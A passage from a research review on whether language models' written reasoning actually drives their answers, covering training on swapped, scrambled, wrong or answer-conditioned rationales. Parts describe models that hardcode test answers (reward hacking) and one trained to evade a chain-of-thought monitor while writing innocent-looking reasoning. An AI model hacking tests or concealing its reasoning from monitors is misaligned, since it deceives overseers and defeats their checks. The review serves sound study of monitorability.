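Accuracy on the kind of maze used in training rose in every case, but the effect on validity varied. The model trained on correct Wilson traces went from 80% to 90% accuracy, and the share of its correct paths with valid traces stayed between 97% and 98%. The model trained on correct random-wall traces improved from 56% to 89%, while its share of valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. It made fewer formatting mistakes but much more often closed cells that were not on its open list. The model trained on swapped Wilson traces reached 99.5% accuracy and produced no valid traces.

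RL may strengthen whatever habit the model already has. Among the models trained on partly swapped Wilson traces, validity rose from 85% to 92% with a quarter swapped, but fell from 81% to 74% with half swapped and from 30% to 13% with three quarters swapped. If most of a model's successful attempts contain valid traces, rewarding success will mostly reward valid traces. But these are only a few runs, and the random-wall model lost far more validity than the half-swapped one from the same starting point.

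### Grade-school word problems

Puduppully and colleagues ran a similar experiment with iGSM, the word problems that Ye and colleagues designed. In one of these, the manatee problem from earlier, each manatee has 18 ilea, and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, which makes 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All numbers wrap around at 23, so a manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14. The problem also gives the number of walruses in an estuary, which is irrelevant, so the trace supplied with the problem leaves it out.

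This problem takes five operations. The models, which had 124 million parameters and a design based on GPT-2, trained on problems with up to 15 operations. They differed only in the traces they were trained on. The researchers tested them on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty, up to 23 operations. Scores near 15% don't show skill, because a model that always answers zero gets about 15% right. Zero is a common answer because a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero.

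| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Fully scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
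| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces scored 81.7%, but most of the test problems were short. It solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, 82% of those with seven and 37% of those with ten. The model trained without traces did better, solving 94% of the problems with seven operations and 58% of those with ten. One possible reason is that most of the swapped-trace model's training signal went into predicting text unrelated to the answer. Matching the length of the swapped traces to the problem made little difference.

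The loss argument predicts this for problems that a model can solve directly. The swapped model learned to get answers from the prompt, which mostly stopped working beyond about ten operations. The clean model could solve longer problems because it wrote down intermediate results and used them.

Models trained on swapped traces did very well on unfamiliar mazes but very badly on longer word problems. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this is because the unfamiliar mazes had a different layout on a grid of the same size, while the longer word problems required more consecutive steps. The form of the answer may also matter. A maze path is itself a long series of moves, so the model can keep computing as it writes the path, but an iGSM answer is a single number.

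### Useful text and ritual text

Scrambling shuffled the tokens of a trace's opening sentences into one block and left the rest intact. The models learned to write such a block and then continue with proper sentences. The checker could not parse the block, so it rejected every one of these traces.

With 30% of sentences scrambled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model with no trace, so the text was clearly helping. In one example, the scrambled block contained the numbers 13 and 22, which the model later correctly used as the values of two quantities it had never properly defined. In another, the model used a 5 from the block instead of a 19, and the mistake carried through to its answer. These examples suggest that the model was storing results in the block, although the researchers did not edit the block to test this.

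Puduppully and colleagues call the swapped model's traces "pure ritual". In two examples, the model answered correctly but wrote a trace that would teach a reader nothing about the problem. Asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote three lines about canned peas and chicken wings, ending in 0, and answered 11. Asked about Gila monsters and skinks in a newt enclosure, it wrote the same three lines with some of the letters changed, and answered 7.

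Both models score zero on validity, so validity alone can't distinguish these cases. It also understates how readable the lightly scrambled traces are. The 10% version left most of the trace readable, and the scrambled part came at the start, where simple quantities are usually looked up. A person could still follow much of the remaining calculation, so this model's matching the clean one without any valid traces is only weak evidence about whether readable reasoning is necessary.

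### Invalid traces after clean training

The model trained only on valid traces also produced invalid ones. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers had an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23. In 384 of those 750 traces, every symbol was defined and every equation was right, so the mistake could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem.

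The details of those 384 invalid traces suggest that they are not examples of decoupling. In 377 of them, some step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of the 377, the wrong quantity happened to have the same value as the right one or to give the same result, and in another 119 the model later multiplied the error by zero. The written numbers still led to the answer in these cases, so the invalid traces are compatible with the model relying completely on its own text.

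The trace was still informative about whether the answer was correct. According to Puduppully and colleagues' counts for 23 operations, 94% of the valid traces ended in a correct answer, compared with 32% of the invalid ones. If the checker were used as a monitor for wrong answers and flagged every invalid trace, it would catch 94% of the wrong answers and leave 68% of the correct ones unflagged, for a g-mean² of about 0.64. However, no real monitor has the exact structure of every problem, and a wrong answer is not the same as misbehaviour.

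The size of the problem may depend on how well the model learned the task. Ye and colleagues reported that their model solved 76.8% of the 23-operation problems with a valid trace. Puduppully and colleagues used the same recipe but reached only 39.7%, and doubling the training raised this to 41.3%.

Puduppully and colleagues also questioned whether leaving out unnecessary calculations shows that a model plans ahead. Ye and colleagues had taken it as evidence of planning that their models almost never calculated quantities they did not need, but all the training traces left out such quantities too. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems left out all unnecessary quantities, down from 99.9%.

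In another test, they kept the text of a problem but asked about a different quantity. The share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on 20-operation problems, and from 1.3% to 9.6% on versions with more irrelevant information. Most of the extra steps belonged to the original question, which suggests that habit had some influence. But more than 90% of the correct answers still contained only the steps the new question required, so the models had mostly adapted to it.

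### How validity develops during training

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) tracked how traces related to answers over up to 200,000 training steps. The models first learned simple facts, such as the heights of Alice, Bob and Chloe, and then answered questions that combined them. If the question is who is tallest, the trace lists the three heights and the answer is Bob. The models saw the individual facts about everyone, but the test questions were about people who had not appeared in any combined training question.

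Traces helped most when the task required consecutive lookups, such as finding the country where Alice's employer has its headquarters. Models trained with traces got all of these right for new people, while models trained without them got none. When sorting three people by some attribute, models trained with traces scored 92% and those trained without them scored 18%.

The researchers measured a gap:

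gap = accuracy of the final answer − accuracy of the answer and trace together

For the comparison and sorting tasks, the gap began near zero because the model could produce neither correct answers nor correct traces. It widened mid-training as the model began to give correct answers with wrong traces, then closed late in training. On harder tasks, the gap was larger and took longer to close. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that models learn a shortcut to the answer before they learn to follow the procedure, and they recommend training longer so that the traces become consistent with the answers.

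The gap doesn't show that models took a shortcut. A model can write that Bob is 71 inches tall when he is 72 and still conclude from its own numbers that he is the tallest. On the sorting task, the researchers gave partial credit for answers but required the combined sequence to be completely correct, which would produce a gap even if the model always followed its trace. The timing still matters for experiments on mismatched data, because a model whose training stops early may produce invalid traces even though every training example was sound. A fair comparison therefore needs models at a similar stage of learning.

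Pengmei and colleagues also looked for the internal states that affected the answer. They found a clear chain of dependence through the model's middle and upper layers on the lookup task, but not on comparison or sorting when the model wrote a trace. Looking for these states is closer to a test of reliance than checking validity is, but they did not track this dependence alongside the gap.

### Should anyone read traces as thoughts?

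*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the maze study, argues that people should stop treating the text before an answer as a record of the model's thinking. A trace may look like human reasoning only because the model trained on human reasoning. The paper accepts that traces can have a meaning that people understand, but says they can help the model without one, and cites the group's question-answering experiments as further support. It also reports that showing people a model's trace made them more likely to accept its wrong answers. It advises against depending on traces for safety monitoring in critical settings and recommends checking the solutions themselves.

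That advice works well for mazes, where a program can easily check a path. It works less well when overseers want to know why a model acted as it did, or when they can't judge the result. The evidence on trust also concerns people deciding whether an answer is right, whereas a monitor looking for an admission of cheating may benefit from the text even if the rest of the reasoning is unsound.

The maze and iGSM studies measured whether traces were valid. They did not edit traces to see whether the answers changed, or test whether a monitor could find misbehaviour in them. The swapped models' answers probably did not depend on the content of their traces, since that content had nothing to do with the problem. For the clean models, an invalid trace could mean that the answer did not depend on the trace, or that it did but the mistake was harmless. Puduppully, Kambhampati and colleagues say they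 did not measure whether traces caused the answers, and they do not dispute that monitoring imperfect traces can be useful.

Their data also provide the best evidence against the stronger position, that the content of a trace is irrelevant. At 20 operations, the model trained on clean traces solved 83% of the problems, while the swapped model and the model with no trace did little better than always answering zero. On the longer problems, the model had to write down real intermediate results, which is when Korbak and colleagues expect monitoring to work best. But a necessary trace can still be wrong, and the clean model's traces became less reliable on these problems.

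## Language models fine-tuned on wrong or unrelated rationales

The maze and iGSM models learned only from their training examples. A pretrained language model usually already bases its answers on the text it has just written, so fine-tuning on mismatched examples has to overcome that tendency. The model can also answer many questions directly, so it can more easily do without written reasoning.

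### Wrong facts with right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned language models on deliberately wrong reasoning. They used questions about a supplied text because a fixed rule can split these into two steps that a program can check. The model first classifies the question, then picks out the facts that answer it.

In one example, the prompt contains ten facts about Morus Hasratyan and the question of who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. In the correct reasoning, the time relation is "during" and the relevant fact is his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, so the answer is the museum. To make the incorrect reasoning for each example, the researchers chose a wrong category and wrong facts but kept the right answer. Both versions follow the same template, so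 they differ in content but not style.

The researchers used three datasets, each with about 3,800 to 5,000 training examples. CoTemp QA, the source of the Hasratyan question, is about events that overlap in time. MARCO contains real search queries with long web passages, and bAbI contains short stories that test simple deduction and counting. The researchers also trained models on the questions and answers alone.

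| Test set | Model | No reasoning | Correct reasoning | Incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

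Training on incorrect reasoning gave higher accuracy than training on correct reasoning in three of the seven comparisons, and accuracy at most about eight points lower in the others. Except for Qwen on MARCO, training on correct reasoning had no real advantage over training on no reasoning. Most of these questions therefore didn't require written steps, and the loss argument implies that wrong reasoning will do little harm to accuracy on such questions.

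The lower scores after training on correct reasoning may mean that the model relies on what it writes. Errors in its reasoning would then lead to wrong answers that a model ignoring its reasoning would avoid. On CoTemp QA, the Qwen model trained this way cited the right facts 79% of the time but named the right category only 47% of the time. Bhambri and colleagues did not edit the reasoning to see whether the answers changed, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

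One example does look like decoupling. After training on incorrect reasoning, the small Llama model classified the Hasratyan question as "overlap", twice cited his job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, and then answered "History Museum of Armenia". Anyone who read only the reasoning would have predicted a different employer.

But the models did not always learn to write wrong reasoning. On CoTemp QA, the same Llama model still cited the right facts 74% of the time. Oddly, on MARCO, both small models cited the right facts more often after training on wrong facts than on right ones. So the reasoning they wrote at test time was often less mismatched than the training data, but on bAbI they never cited all the right facts.

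### What the 28% figure means

Bhambri and colleagues report that correct traces led to correct solutions on only 28% of test problems. This figure seems to be the share of all problems on which both the trace and the answer were right, not the share of correct traces that led to a right answer. On CoTemp QA, the small Llama model trained on correct reasoning cited the right facts on 79.4% of problems. It had a correct trace but a wrong answer on 51.8% of problems, which leaves 27.6% with both right. On this reading, about a third of the traces with the right facts led to the right answer.

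That is still low, since the cited fact normally contains the answer. Strict scoring may be part of the reason. Some questions have more than one answer, and this model scored 57% with partial credit, compared with 40% for strict accuracy. The model may also have read the right fact but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. Neither case would show that the answer was independent of the text.

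The researchers also ran a chi-squared test, which checks whether right reasoning and right answers occur together more often than expected by chance. For the two small models trained on incorrect reasoning, the statistics were 0.34 and 2.93, both below the significance threshold of 3.84. They concluded that reasoning and answers were independent, which is too strong because failing to detect a link doesn't prove that there isn't one. Still, the result is consistent with decoupling. They didn't run the test on the models trained on correct reasoning, which would have been a useful comparison.

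### Which traces people found clear

In a separate study, 100 people rated four kinds of reasoning for CoTemp QA questions, with 25 people per kind. One group saw long traces written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Two others saw another model's summaries or explanations of those traces, and the last group saw the correct two-step reasoning. On a five-point scale, the two-step reasoning scored 4.86 for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion, and the R1 traces scored 3.31. People also found the R1 traces much more demanding to read, rating them 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the two-step reasoning.

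The researchers fine-tuned four models on each kind of reasoning. People found the R1 traces hardest to follow, but these traces gave the highest accuracy for all but one model, and the two-step reasoning gave the lowest.

These ratings provide little evidence about monitorability, because a two-sentence trace that cites the wrong fact could score well for clarity and still mislead a monitor. Nobody rated the incorrect traces, which were probably just as easy to read because they used the same template. The participants also didn't have to predict or detect anything about the model.

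### Wrong answers that follow from the reasoning

Developers who filter training data by final answer usually discard attempts that get the answer wrong. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained models on these attempts. They sampled 64 solutions per problem from larger models, mainly a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the solutions with right answers, the solutions with wrong answers, or solutions written by people.

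On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% after training on model solutions with right answers and 40% after training on model solutions with wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39%, 58% and 59% respectively. But on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, Gemma-2-2B scored 16% after training on model solutions with wrong answers and 36% after training on those with right answers.

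In each of these wrong examples, the written steps lead to the final answer, so the examples are not mismatched pairs. The result shows that flawed reasoning can be useful training data, but not that models can learn to answer without their reasoning.

Chandra and colleagues think the wrong attempts helped partly because many of their steps were sound. They inspected ten of the Gemma model's wrong-answer attempts and found only minor errors in six. Of ten right-answer attempts, four had fundamental flaws. One of these four was an attempt to count the ways a student can choose four courses, including English and at least one mathematics course. The model counted some combinations twice, but its final sum, 3 + 3 + 3, gave the correct answer of 9. Training on even this invalid trace shouldn't teach the model to ignore its written reasoning, because the 9 follows from the written sum.

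To find out how much error a model could tolerate, the researchers mixed in solutions full of invented formulas and false claims, all with wrong answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell steadily:

| Share of fully flawed solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Before fine-tuning, the model had scored 12% with no examples in its prompt. The decline looks very different from Bhambri and colleagues' results, in which wrong content often made little difference. It isn't evidence that the model relied on its reasoning either, because the training answers were wrong here too, and a model that learns to produce wrong answers will score badly whether or not it uses its reasoning.

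### Contradiction or unfamiliar style

Chandra and colleagues' other explanation is that models learn more easily from text close to what they would write themselves. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.55 to 0.59 on the model-written ones. The researchers had the larger Gemma model reword the human solutions without changing their content. The rewording raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, the 9B model's best result from any training set.

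The rewording experiment suggests that familiar style helps, but perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, fell only slightly, from 3.996 to 3.873. The rewording may have helped in some other way, for example by making the steps clearer. Familiar style can't be enough on its own, since the fully flawed solutions had about the same starting loss as the good ones and still reduced accuracy to 8%.

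Style matters in research on mismatched pairs because the reasoning and the answer often come from different sources. If a developer pairs one model's reasoning with another model's answer, any harm could come from the contradiction between them or just from the unfamiliar text. In 2026, researchers found that training a model on outputs that contradicted its own reasoning made it less capable, and that removing the contradictory pairs prevented this.

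There is good evidence that training on an unfamiliar style can also harm a model. Fine-tuning on another model's ordinary replies can make a model much worse at long mathematical problems, even when the other model is stronger. A little training on the model's own earlier text usually restores most of the lost performance, which suggests that the model still has the skill but is reasoning in a style it hasn't practised.

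Style alone, however, doesn't explain the contradiction result well. The pairs that remained after filtering came from the same source as the removed pairs, so their unfamiliar style should still have done harm. Both effects are probably real, but they matter differently for oversight. A model that reasons badly in an unfamiliar style may still base every answer on what it writes, whereas training on contradictory pairs encourages the model to answer without relying on its written reasoning. Because both effects can lower accuracy, an editing test is needed to distinguish them.

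### Reasoning that changes behaviour despite clean answers

Models don't always learn to ignore reasoning that conflicts with the answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with some test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by hacking, which here meant writing code that treated the wrong test as a special case. When the prompt urged it to pass the tests even if it had to hack, it did so 28% of the time.

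The researchers used another model and manual checks to remove any solutions that hacked, then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples with the urging removed from the prompt. The model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind, even though every training answer was honest. When the researchers left the urging in the training prompts, hacking decreased.

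The most likely cause is the reasoning in the training examples. Half of the traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the problem asks for the largest of three numbers. The reasoning includes a plan to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the wrong test, but the code returns the largest. Most of the examples did not have this kind of mismatch between reasoning and code. Of ten that the researchers picked at random, seven had innocent reasoning that led naturally to the code.

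A commenter on the post suggested that the examples taught the model to think more about passing tests, while the model still tended to make its answers consistent with its thoughts. This explanation fits the two terms of the training loss, and it implies that the hacking increased because the model continued to rely on its reasoning. With so few examples, most of them consistent, training may have changed what the model wrote long before it could weaken the link between the reasoning and the answer.

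The honest code could also have carried some hidden influence from the original prompt. Models can pick up traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits, but usually only when they share an origin with the model that wrote the text. To test this, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o hacked more than it had before training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did after training with the urging left in, so hidden influence can't easily account for the whole effect.

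Training on the code without the reasoning would be a better test. Commenters proposed this, and the lead researcher agreed it would be valuable. The team also didn't test a monitor. A model that writes more about passing tests might be easier to catch when it hacks, even though it hacks more often.

### Testing reliance after mismatched training

Wang and colleagues measured reliance after mismatched training only in their small arithmetic models. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues ran a related experiment on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a pretrained reasoning model, in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026).

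The researchers used three tasks: finding the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected block of 1s in a grid. They chose tasks on which another model, Qwen3-4B, scored below 20% without a chain of thought and above 90% with one. For each task, they took 5,000 examples, kept the right answers, and replaced the reasoning with reasoning from a different task. They trained one copy of OLMo on these altered examples and, for comparison, a second copy on the original reasoning.

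To test the models, they recorded the probability of a model's answer after its own reasoning. They then substituted reasoning of the same length from an unrelated task and measured the probability of the same answer again. They called the resulting score substantivity:

substantivity = (log p_original − log p_replaced) / −(log p_original + log p_replaced)

A score of zero means the replacement did not change the answer's probability, and a score near 1 means it made the answer far less likely. For example, a fall from 50% to 5% gives 0.62. The scale exaggerates small changes when a model is confident, so a fall from 99% to 90% gives 0.83.

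As training on unrelated reasoning continued, the model's substantivity fell relative to that of the copy trained on correct reasoning. In an example from the grid task, the model trained on unrelated reasoning wrote about a different problem and still gave the right answer. This is the most direct evidence that mismatched fine-tuning can make a language model's answers independent of its written reasoning.

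However, both the training and test prompts told the model to write about the unrelated task, so it may have learned to ignore its reasoning only when told to write something irrelevant. Its own reasoning was also irrelevant before the researchers replaced it, so the replacement could hardly have made much difference. The same replacement gave the comparison model a kind of text it had not trained on, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar text can distort the scores.

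They also found it difficult to keep accuracy high while training on unrelated reasoning, which is unsurprising on tasks that models can rarely solve without writing out their steps. They did not test an outside monitor, but one would have quickly detected that the reasoning was about a different task.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to train a language model on mismatched rationales and answers under ordinary prompts and then measure both how much the model relies on its reasoning and how accurate a monitor is. Researchers have already built good tests for each of these measurements.

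*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) provides an exact test of whether a model relies on its written reasoning. The model tracks four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps and writes down the full arrangement after each one. Xin changes one written arrangement to a different valid one and lets the model continue. A program can compute both the true answer and the answer that follows from the edit, so Xin can distinguish a model that follows the edit from one that silently corrects it or makes some other mistake.

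Across 25 models, those that were better at the task followed edits more often. The rate was 16–18% for the two smallest Qwen3 models and at least 97% for the two 14-billion-parameter ones. No model repaired the edit more than 6% of the time. Lanham and colleagues had found that larger models often relied less on their reasoning, but many questions in that study didn't require reasoning. Here, models with no chain of thought scored at chance on problems with four or more swaps. But the post-trained 14-billion-parameter model solved 58% of the two-swap problems directly, so the task includes both problems that need written steps and problems that often don't.

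In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested models whose reasoning had become less informative. One was a Qwen2.5-7B model they had trained to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor. It often described a general solution in its reasoning and then wrote a program with the test answers built in. Hidden tests showed that 86% of its solutions were hacks, but a monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of them.

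At its worst, mismatched training might produce this same pattern of sensible reasoning followed by an answer that doesn't come from it. But the cause here was pressure to evade a monitor. In Anwar and colleagues' other two cases, the causes were training for shorter reasoning and training on documents that described a monitor. None of the three models was trained on mismatched pairs for this purpose.

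An experimenter could combine these methods. One reasoning model would write all the training traces, which would keep their style the same. One copy of the model would then train on the original traces, another on traces swapped between similar problems, a third on traces with random errors but right answers, and a fourth on answers alone. All four would get the same prompts, which would never ask for irrelevant reasoning. The experimenter should also repeat the three runs that include traces, this time applying the loss only to the answers, where decoupling would be hardest to notice.

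The box problems would test whether each copy still followed edits to its reasoning. If the loss argument is right, the copies trained on mismatched traces should ignore many edits on two-swap problems, and should fail on longer problems because they can't solve them without writing out the steps. A fixed monitor would also check for hacks in coding tasks unlike those in the training data, once with the chain of thought and once without it. If the monitor caught as many hacks as before from a copy that ignored edits, that copy's chain of thought would still have revealed its hacks even though the copy didn't need it. If the monitor's accuracy fell only for the copies trained on mismatched traces, the mismatch would be the likely cause. If these copies ignored edits to the box problems but still followed their reasoning when writing code, the habit of ignoring reasoning would not have spread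 beyond the kind of problem where they learned it.

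## Rationales written backwards from a known answer

Developers often write reasoning for an answer they already have, though they seldom attach the wrong reasoning to a problem on purpose. Reasoning written for a known answer usually leads to it, so the example looks sound. But a model trained on many such examples may learn to settle on a conclusion and then argue for it.

### Why developers start from the answer

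Questions with checked answers are much easier to find than written reasoning that reaches those answers. A model can generate the reasoning by attempting the questions itself, but this produces no usable examples for questions it always gets wrong. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) added a step for these questions that they called rationalisation. They marked the right option in the prompt, had the model write a rationale for it, and kept the rationale if it ended in that option. Then they removed the mark and trained the model on the example as if it had never seen the answer. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, this step raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. It made little difference on GSM8K.

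Some of these rationales did not support the answer they were written for. When GPT-J was asked where an American town's courthouse is likely to be, with "center of town" marked as correct, it wrote about the capital city and then answered "center of town". In *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), people judged rationales that a 20-billion-parameter model wrote for known yes-or-no answers, and found that only 48% supported the answer. In one rationale, the model wrote that the atheist writer Sam Harris is a Hindu and that Shiva is a Hindu god, then concluded that Harris does not worship Shiva.

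Developers still use rationales written from a known answer, and stronger models write more convincing ones. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a teacher model that sees both the question and the solution, so it only has to explain how to get from one to the other. A student model then trains on these explanations. *SkillFactory* (2025) gives its model the answer to hard problems but forbids it to mention the hint.

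Removing the hint before training is important. When Zelikman and colleagues left some hints in the training prompts, the model learned that the right answer always matched the hint. When asked where Billy might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France, the model argued for the airport but answered "train station". We would expect this from the loss argument, because the model could predict the answer from the hint alone.

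Because the student doesn't see the hint, a backward rationale can help it predict the answer, while a swapped trace would not. Any harm therefore has to come from how knowing the answer shaped the text. A writer who knows the answer can state it in the first line, or go straight to it without trying anything else. The student learns to write the same way without knowing the answer.

### Measuring the answer's influence

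Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this influence anchoring and propose three measures of it in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. By reverse chain-of-thought generation, they mean writing reasoning C from a question X and a known answer A. To illustrate the measures with invented numbers, suppose X is "Why do leaves look green?" and A is "Chlorophyll reflects green light."

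**Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning:

lexical = Σ idf(w) · min(n_C(w), n_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) · n_A(w)

The sums cover the answer's content words, except those already in the question, such as "green". n_C(w) and n_A(w) count how often the word w occurs in the reasoning and in the answer, and idf(w) gives rare words more weight. Suppose the weights are 6 for "chlorophyll", 3 for "reflects" and 1 for "light". Reasoning that uses "reflects" and "light" but not "chlorophyll" scores (3 + 1)/10 = 0.4.

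**Trajectory anchoring** is how much easier the reasoning is to predict, token by token, for a model that can see the answer:

trajectory = average over t of [H(next token | X, C up to t) − H(next token | X, A, C up to t)]

Suppose the reasoning so far is "Something in the leaf must". Given only the question, a model assigns equal probability to four possible next words, an entropy of 2 bits. Given the answer as well, it assigns equal probability to only two, an entropy of 1 bit, so the gap at this point is 1 bit. The score can be high even if the reasoning never uses a word from the answer. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measured the gap at five points in each trace.

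**Probabilistic anchoring** is how much the finished reasoning helps a model predict the answer:

probabilistic = [ℓ(A | X, C) − ℓ(A | X)] / −ℓ(A | X)

Here ℓ is the average log₂ probability of the answer's tokens, and the score is limited to the range 0 to 1. If ℓ is −4 given only the question and −3 after the reasoning, the score is 1/4 = 0.25. Good reasoning should also make its answer easier to predict, so only an unusually high score is suspicious.

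### Hiding the answer and outlining first

Peng and colleagues took 10,000 queries that people had sent to chatbots on the LMArena website and had a large model, Qwen3-Max, write polished answers. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, then wrote reasoning for these answers under different instructions. One instruction simply asked for the reasoning. Two others told the model to hide the answer while reasoning, and the second included threats of punishment.

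The fourth instruction was the researchers' own method, structural skeleton-guided reasoning (SSR). The model first writes an outline of abstract steps with labels such as "plan", "infer" and "evaluate". Each step names an operation without its result, for example "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the outline, with the answer still visible.

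On the scale below, 50 is the median of the four methods, and 0 is the average for reasoning written without the answer. The lexical scores are averages over individual traces, so they fit this scale only roughly.

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
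| Outline first (SSR) | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced word overlap but increased the answer's influence on the writing. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear. To avoid giving the answer away, the model may have to keep checking its text against the answer. They suggest tests of this explanation, such as measuring how much attention the model pays to the answer, but did not run them.

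The evidence for the increase is also weak. With Qwen3-8B, the trajectory score rose by only about one point. An earlier version of the study used a different measure, and the increase on that measure did not hold up after recalibration. It is safer to conclude that hiding the answer fails to remove its influence than that hiding it strengthens that influence. The outline lowered all three scores with both models, although 45% of the 4B model's SSR traces still scored above 50 on trajectory or probabilistic anchoring.

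### How well the students did

To see whether anchoring affects what a student learns, Peng and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter model write reasoning for 100,000 queries and trained several students on it. They also tested a distilled version, SSR-D, in which they first fine-tuned the large model to write in the outline format. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Training data | ArenaHard | EQ-Bench 3 | IFEval | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
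|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Plain | 50.8 | 76.4 | 80.0 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide | 51.5 | 77.5 | 81.2 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide, with threats | 52.8 | 78.3 | 81.5 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| SSR | 56.3 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| SSR-D | 59.5 | 86.1 | 83.7 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The first four tests cover open-ended requests, emotional understanding, following precise instructions and long conversations. GPQA-Diamond covers graduate-level science, and AIME covers competition mathematics. SSR-D beat the hiding methods by up to about 10 points, with the largest gaps on AIME. AIME has only 30 problems, so a 10-point gap is three problems.

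Every version of the training made Qwen3-8B much worse at AIME. Peng and colleagues attribute this partly to the answer's visibility and partly to a lack of comparable mathematics in the training data, but the experiment can't separate the two. SSR-D's success is also hard to interpret. Its teacher had learned from outlines of Qwen3-Max's reasoning, which may account for some of the gain. In the training loss as Peng and colleagues write it, the student is also given the answer while it learns to produce the outline and the reasoning, which is the mismatch the method is supposed to reduce.

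Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, better isolated the effect of showing a model the answer. Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning for the same 935 mathematics problems twice, once without the answer and once with the answer and a request to arrive at it. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and trained a copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on reasoning written without the answer scored 95.1% on 500 of the MATH problems and 71.7% on AIME, while the other copy scored 78.9% and 44.4%. Cutting the reasoning written without the answer to the length of the other set barely changed its result, so length did not cause the gap.

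Most of the damage came from asking the model to arrive at the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the student scored 90.7%. Students scored about 94% with two prompts worded more neutrally. This seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' result for hiding, but telling a model to work out an answer is different from telling it to conceal one, and the two studies used very different questions.

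The harm also depends on the task. Lee and colleagues found no harm on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, which may help explain why rationalisation did no visible harm in STaR. When they imitated STaR on mathematics, using backward rationales only for problems the model had failed to solve, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.2%.

### Do students learn to justify conclusions already reached?

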